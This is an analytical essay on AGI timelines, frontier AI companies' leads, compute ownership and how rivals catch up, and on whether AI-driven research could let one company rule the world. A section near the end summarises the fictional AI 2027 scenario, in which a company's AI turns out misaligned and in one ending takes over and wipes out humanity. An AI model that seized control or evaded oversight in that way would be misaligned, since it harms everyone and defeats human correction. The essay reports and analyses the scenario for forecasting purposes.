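Less than three months later, the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

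In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they treat as AGI, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

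They took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which their model had not predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But those runs were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters have not settled why it was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, are a safer guide.

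METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI.

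Tadepalli's other objection matters more for a forecast about AGI. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, which provides little evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is expert at everything. People who expect AGI late usually think this step will be slow because it needs data from fields outside AI research. Someone can accept everything METR found about Anthropic and still hold that view.

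Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes an intermediate position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The group's dates have moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had reached late 2029, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put it at mid-2028 in April, and it moved to November 2027 in August. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original forecast, moved its date only from 2032 to 2031 over a similar period. New evidence in 2026 gave forecasters good reason to change their minds, but when a median shifts by two years in seven months,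 the range around it is more useful than the median.

### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel gets new questions roughly every month and sometimes answers old ones again, so the institute can see how opinions change.

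The eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included one on AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they would expect this if it happens.

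The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 under the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly, but a headline that reads "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

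The institute published AGI dates for the experts and superforecasters but not for the public. All three groups forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expect a gap of nearly twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do every desk job. The AI Futures Project expects a far shorter gap, which accounts for much of the difference between its AGI dates and the superforecasters'.

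The panel answered before the evidence of autumn 2026, and AI progress had begun to outpace its forecasts even before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. This is a reason to expect the panel's AGI dates to move earlier, but being months out on software tasks doesn't prove that the panel is decades out on AGI.

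The wording of the questions has also drawn criticism. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and had panellists consider which would best match reality. A critic objected that even the slow scenario was demanding. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. There was no option for anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower progress as well, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic still has a point, because the label "slow" suggests that such a scenario is the least people should expect.

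The institute also made a plainer mistake in reporting the answers. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute treated these shares as probabilities and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist sees a 60% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. The most likely vote share is 100%, although the panellist's probability of rapid progress is 60%. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The eighth wave's AGI question avoids the problem because panellists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

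Small changes in wording can also shift AGI forecasts by decades. AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave much later dates for AI that could take over every occupation than for AI that could do every task, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. LEAP's definition refers to every occupation, which may be one reason its dates are so late.

### The crowd and the founders of DeepMind

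The Metaculus crowd's date for general AI is April 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from LEAP's superforecasters. The Metaculus date is earlier even though its definition includes assembling a model car, which needs robotics, while LEAP's covers only desk work. Some of the gap comes from how the questions are settled. One convincing demonstration can settle the Metaculus question, but LEAP's requires most of a panel to agree that AI beats strong professionals in every desk job. Some of the gap probably comes from who takes part, because people choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who follow AI closely are more likely to choose this one.

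Demis Hassabis said in May that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He also said he had chosen some of his words to make governments and economists feel more urgency. By October he expected AGI, on his strict definition, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, gave an earlier date for a lower standard. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports that on 25 November he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. By this he means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Since that is well short of matching the best human minds, he and Hassabis could both be right.

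| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, with no slowdown |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | AI that passes four set tests, one of them with a robot | April 2030 |
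| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every desk job | 2047, if this century |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

Hassabis and Legg have an interest in making their company's work sound important. But Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. On the evidence available in December 2026, dates around 2030 for a loose definition of AGI are more believable than dates around 2050. For a definition as strict as LEAP's, the question is much more open, because it depends on work that nobody has found a good way to measure.

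### What an early date leaves open

If a company could rule the world only by means of AGI, the probability that it will do so by the end of 2040 is the probability that AGI arrives in time, multiplied by the probability of company rule given that it does. LEAP's experts put AGI by 2039 at about 20%, while an optimist might say 95%. Replacing the first figure with the second multiplies the probability of company rule by less than five, if nothing else changes. Estimates of the probability that AGI would lead to company rule can differ far more, for example from one in a thousand to one in three. The date of AGI matters even less to a forecaster who expects a company to grow too large for governments to refuse, because that doesn't strictly require AGI.

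The date could also affect the other factor, but it isn't obvious in which direction. If AGI comes in 2028, governments will have had little time to pass laws or build up expertise. If it comes in 2045, they will have had longer to prepare, but the leading company will also have had longer to buy up its rivals and make itself indispensable.

The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown in its dates for AGI. But forcing a company to slow down is one of the main ways a government could stop it from ruling the world. Anyone who uses those dates unadjusted in a forecast of company rule is therefore also assuming that governments won't force a slowdown.

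A forecaster also has to say what happens after the date. Mowshowitz distinguishes when an AI gains some ability from when it affects the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when AIs are visibly in charge. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. METR's findings strongly changed his view of the timing but only moderately changed his view of the acceleration.

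An early date doesn't favour any particular company either. Google DeepMind, which Tadepalli and others had ruled out, released models that put it back among the leaders in the same autumn that many forecasters moved their dates earlier. AGI had apparently come closer while the gap between the leading companies' public models had narrowed.

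## Judging whether one company would be first, and by how much

If companies build AGI, one of them will almost certainly be first, but the size of its lead matters a great deal. A lead of three weeks, unlike one of three years, would leave the company hardly any time to turn its AGI into power before a rival has one too. Forecasters can estimate a lead from test scores, the months a rival needs to match a result, shares of the world's compute, and what they can learn about unreleased models, but these measures often give different estimates.

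### Who was ahead in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a closely watched ranking called the Intelligence Index. A model's score is a weighted average of nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

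| 2026 | First place | Score | Next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | 50 | Anthropic, 49 |
| Late February | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57 | Anthropic, 53 |
| Late April | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | 60 | Anthropic, 57 |
| Early June | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | 61 | OpenAI, 60 |
| 9 September | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | 53 | |
| 27 October | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | 58 | OpenAI, 57 |
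| 28 October | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 60 | Anthropic, 58 |
| Mid-November | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | at least 61 | OpenAI |

The first two rows come from two articles in The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The next two come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June. That copy ranks GPT-5.5 above every model except Opus 4.8, so OpenAI must have led between Google and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the September tie. Carbon's score comes from a Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison described.

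The company in first place changed at least five times in under eleven months, not counting the tie. No company in the table led the next by more than four points.

Scores from different parts of the year cannot be compared, because the tests changed. Claude Opus 5 led with 61 in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests with harder ones, and 53 was then enough for first place, although no model had got worse.

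The leader is different on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In the week to 22 November, Google's models held the top three places and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is

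1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon was 24 points above Fable 5.2 and 39 above Kimi K3, so voters should prefer it to Fable 5.2 about 53% of the time and to Kimi K3 about 56%. Gaps this small, which make 22nd place look close to first, can hide considerable differences in ability, because most questions people type into a chatbot are too easy to show how far apart two models are at hard work. Voters also preferred GPT-5 to its cut-down version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, although the smaller model is considerably worse on some tests.

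Both rankings omit things that would matter in a race to AGI. They compare single models, but a company with more chips can run more copies of its model at once. They also cover only models that the testers could access.

### How far behind the others are

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

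Both gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. On 27 October the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, because Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. It also drops a test of office work called GDPval-AA. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is within the margin of error of the best models from Anthropic and Meta. Some of the wider gap therefore comes from tests that are harder to game, and some may come from dropping a test that suited the Chinese model.

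A gap between models is easier to understand in months than in points, but the number of months depends on how one counts. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on its index, which combines many tests. It compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, more than twice the lag Epoch AI reported. The lag also measures only how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower may need much longer than that to reach the leader's present level if it is short of chips.

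The AI Futures Project cited the four-month figure in August but suspected that the true gap was larger. The group reasoned that if the gap were four months, a Chinese model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, should already exist, but none seemed to.

Other measurements support the suspicion. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 tests, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, which inflates the scores of those who do it most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months in hacking and about 7 months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also found that since 2023 Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind American ones, with a range of 4 to 14.

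A lead of six to nine months fits this evidence better than a lead of four. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, such a lead means the leader's AI can do tasks three to six times as long as its followers' AI can. That is a big commercial advantage, but followers have so far reached the same ability within a year. The publicly visible leads among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were much shorter, from a few weeks to a few months.

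### Who has the chips

Compute is the hardest advantage to copy. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned more AI compute than anyone else, thanks to chips it designs itself. Microsoft was a distant second, with the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Amazon had about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over a million. These five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies in China together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

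These figures don't establish that Google will win the race, because they count the chips a company owns rather than the chips it uses to build AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its compute among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use.

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimated use instead of ownership.

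| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Not all of this compute goes into better models, since OpenAI used about half of its own to serve customers in 2025.

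These estimates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a table for December 2026 could look very different. Compute also did not decide who led the rankings. Anthropic started 2026 with about two-thirds as much as OpenAI but spent more of the year in first place. Better research can evidently decide the order when one company has twice the compute of another, though it may not when the difference is tenfold.

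In November 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus expected the organisation with the most compute on 1 January 2028 to hold 25.4% of the world's total (*What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity*, 2025). Such a company would be formidable, but everyone else together would have about three times as much compute. A forecaster who expects one company to leave all the others behind has to explain how it would do so with a minority of the chips, or why its share would be far larger than 25.4%.

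### Mythos, a model kept from the public

Public rankings can miss a company's lead. The best recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. In early June the Intelligence Index put Anthropic about one point ahead of OpenAI, although Anthropic had already had a considerably stronger model for at least two months.

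Nobody can say exactly when rivals caught up with Mythos Preview, because most of them could not test it, but later releases put some limits on the date. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot published those results itself and may have picked tests that suited its model, yet Kimi K3 still lost most of them. In early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. If Fable 5.1 is at least as good at general work as Mythos Preview was, OpenAI took at most about five months to match Mythos Preview.

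The lead in hacking probably lasted longer. Epoch AI found in its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that claim, but Epoch AI later measured a gap of six to seven months for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which is within his range.

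By the end of October GLM-5.3 was already a dangerous tool. Epoch AI's researchers used it to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Some abilities of the kind that worried Anthropic were therefore available to anyone who could download a model, about half a year after Anthropic had decided to restrict its own. This does not prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, since attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

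Even a publicly available model can be hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the model's safeguards routed about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score partly reflects Opus's performance. Anthropic did not release the unrestricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to the public, and outsiders could not evaluate it independently.

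This uncertainty favours those who forecast company rule, because a company with a secret AGI might appear level with its rivals in the public rankings. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and need customers to help pay for them, so a company that kept its best model back for years would have to find the money elsewhere while its rivals sold their best models.

### How rivals catch up

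In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. The question is practical because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

One way to catch up is to copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals had similar models within months. Much of the help comes from knowing that something is possible, because a rival can then assign researchers to it without fear of wasting their time.

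A rival that copies the leader would still be behind. Even with the full recipe on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. The richest laboratories also learn from poorer ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Staff moves therefore spread knowledge between the leading companies, but they do less to help a poor laboratory overtake a rich one.

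A follower can gain more through distillation, which means putting many questions to the leader's stronger model and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) can be enough, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

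The technique also has limits. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 72%, the largest of the smaller models 62%, and the smallest 34%. Models made this way may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Reasoning ability usually also requires a lot of trial and error by the model itself, which the follower has to pay for. The leader can also stop the copying by withholding its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

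Theft would be quicker than any of these. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents, although it thought they might protect their weights better than they protect their systems in general. Theft could wipe out a lead built up over years, but the thief would need plenty of chips to run the model, and would fall behind again when the victim trained the next one, unless the thief could steal that too.

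Shared suppliers help keep the leading companies close together. Nvidia sells to nearly all of them. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, although all three build competing models. Suppliers could cut off a rival in the last stage of a race, but so far they have preferred the income.

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot catch up, though a major breakthrough might let them. This fits the record of Chinese developers, who have stayed some months behind for years without dropping out or taking the lead. The leading American companies have similar amounts of compute and copy one another quickly, and none has stayed ahead for long. Secrecy and withheld models might lengthen a lead from weeks to half a year. A lead of several years would require something else, such as a big difference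 in compute or AI that speeds up its own development.

### Some company, or a particular one

The chance that some company is first is always higher than the chance that a particular company is. People who predict that Google will rule the world often give reasons that apply equally to its rivals. A simple test is to write down a probability for every serious contender, plus one for "anyone else", and check that they add up to 100%. Someone who gives Google 80% leaves 20% for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer combined.

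Google's year shows how badly confident forecasts about one company can fail. When Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind in August, SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, concluded in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero", citing the loss of research staff and how Google divided its compute. On 3 September Google's best model was tenth on the Intelligence Index, and Meta's AI chief joked "gemini who?", as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. Eight weeks later Google was first. In 2018 informed people had made the opposite mistake of thinking no one could catch Google.

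The SemiAnalysis argument had some merit, since staff departures and a shortage of compute do hold a laboratory back. But assigning a probability of zero ruled out the possibility that a good model was already in training where outsiders could not see it.

The rankings give a crude starting point for estimating each company's chance of building AGI first. In the table above, Anthropic held or shared first place for about half of 2026, while OpenAI and Google each led alone for about a quarter. If AGI came within a year or so and the race stayed as it was, these fractions would be reasonable first guesses. For a later date, the chances should be closer to equal, with more given to companies that are now behind, because the order would have more time to change. Google owns chips, which is a reason to put its chance somewhat above a quarter, but it also rents them to a rival, which is a reason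 not to go far above that. A forecaster who puts the chance of rule by some company at 4% should therefore put the chance of rule by Google at not much more than 1%, unless Google would be more likely than the others to turn a lead into power.

Foreign policy experts disagree about whether there will be a small group of leaders at all. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens. The ability to build it would be concentrated, according to 46%, while 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% chose a point near the middle, which suggests that most respondents held one of two opposing views rather than being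 unsure.

Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The survey is better evidence of what people in foreign policy expect than of what will happen. The council recruited mainly from its own members and partner institutes, and only 39% of respondents rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America.

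The most concentrated option on the scale was two or three actors, so respondents could not answer that there would be only one. Three companies could also all be capable of building advanced AI while one of them was a year ahead of the others. More than 60% of respondents thought that nationalising a leading AI laboratory would further concentrate the ability to build advanced AI, but the leader would then no longer be a company acting for itself.

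## Would AI that does AI research widen the lead?

The leading AI companies were only weeks or months apart in 2026, which leaves the leader little time to take over the world before rivals catch up. People who still expect one company to rule usually argue that once the leader's AI can do the research that produces the next AI, the leader will speed up and its rivals will fall years behind.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This would be a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress keeps speeding up, which many people now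 call recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

### How six months could become five years

If one company is six months ahead of its only rival and both progress at the same steady speed, the lead stays at six months. By the time the rival reaches the leader's present level, the leader has made another six months of progress.

Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to make the company's progress ten times as fast. The rival gets the same boost six months later, when its AI reaches the same level. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the old speed.

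| Months from the start | Gap if nobody speeds up | Gap if the leader speeds up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 33 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 6 | 60 |

In the first six months the leader makes 60 months of progress and the rival makes six, so the gap grows from 6 months to 60. Then the rival speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. A rival 60 months behind in December 2026 would have had models only as good as the best of December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

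The rival, though, stays six months behind in time. As long as it follows the same path, the gap in ability equals the leader's progress over the past six months. If the leader's progress stalled, the rival would catch up six months later. To rule the world, the leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, keep speeding up, or stop the rival from following.

The numbers depend heavily on the tenfold speed-up. At double speed, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead grows to only 12 months. If the rival's weaker AI already made its research one and a half times as fast, the rival would reach the leader's starting level in four months, and the gap would stop growing at eight months.

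### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, this AI helps the company improve its training methods 50% faster. Competitors have matched its older model by then, so it releases a newer one. But it tells the public little about how much its AI helps with research, and outsiders begin to lose track of what the company can do.

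In the scenario AI 2027, the main Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. AI 2027 estimates that stealing OpenBrain's model would make China's AI research nearly 50% faster. Because a stolen model could speed up the thief's own research, AI that does AI research makes theft more damaging to a lead than it is today.

By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI is better at AI research than any person, and algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. The company then finds evidence that the AI is misaligned, and from there the story has two endings. In the racing ending, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears China, and its AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity. In the more hopeful ending, the company slows down, gets its American rivals' compute with the government's help,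 and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

In the first ending the AI rules the world, and in the second OpenBrain's leaders share power with the government. In both, China's AI is behind but still strong enough that the American AI makes a deal with it. So even in the best-known story of an intelligence explosion, where AI research speeds up 50 times or more, a lead of months doesn't give one company sole control.

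Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar claim about countries in 2024, arguing that a lead of months could be militarily decisive during an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports him if the speed-up is large enough. A two-month lead would amount to more than eight years of progress at the old pace if research ran 50 times as fast, but only four months if it ran twice as fast.

### Would gradual progress prevent it?

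Early writers on superintelligence, including Nick Bostrom, took seriously the possibility that one project's AI would improve itself too suddenly for anyone to react. Sceptics replied that technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate.

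In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but rejected the conclusion. He thought that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the whole world of 1910, so a lead of about 30 years would have been enough then. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, whether or not it chose to.

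He also explained how a company could build such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Every project can use what others publish plus its own secrets, so the project with the most valuable secrets stays ahead. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

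Readers replied that a private company was too small for this. A company with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would hardly be a company in the ordinary sense. With less compute, it would need income to keep up, but a company that hoarded its inventions would earn less than rivals that sold theirs, and so could buy fewer computers. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure came from comparing great powers, while an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest.

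Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had commanded an even smaller fraction of Mexico's wealth and ruled the country within three years. He also noted that DeepMind had survived for years on its parent's money. But he came to think the point about income was a strong one, because in a fast-growing economy the backers of a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with everyone else. A government could avoid this by taxing everyone else. He later said the original argument contained a big mistake, though at least one reviewer thought its main point still held.

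The objection about size is weaker than it was in 2019. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would need only about three doublings, rather than 17, to match the total. AI compute is a small part of the world economy, but it is the part that matters most for building better AI. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that the hoarding is also real. The objection about income is stronger, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to most of their best models to pay for their chips.

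The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more broadly in 2026 for expecting many powerful AIs and no single ruler. For one AI to pull away, he said, its ability has to double in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader six months ahead can train only one or two before its rival starts training its own. He also suspects that improvements get harder to find, which would help followers narrow the gap.

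A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to several working together. Millidge compares this to strategy games, in which the strongest player tends to pull ahead until the others unite against it. The comparison is weaker if the leader speeds up tenfold, because five rivals who are each five years behind would still be behind if they worked together. They could pool their chips, but only if they noticed in time that the leader was pulling ahead. Millidge holds his view weakly, and his conditions are more useful than his conclusion because people can measure some of them.

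### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI has published the most detail. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's researchers had AI agents doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The company said it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output, and in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once.

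OpenAI's follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finished real tasks from researchers without help. The tasks were sorted by how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

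This is fast progress from a low base. Suppose a research project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success. Agents working alone would finish about 2% of such projects. If the success rate per task rose to 90%, they would finish 59%, so the shift from assistant to researcher could be quite abrupt even if the rate rises smoothly.

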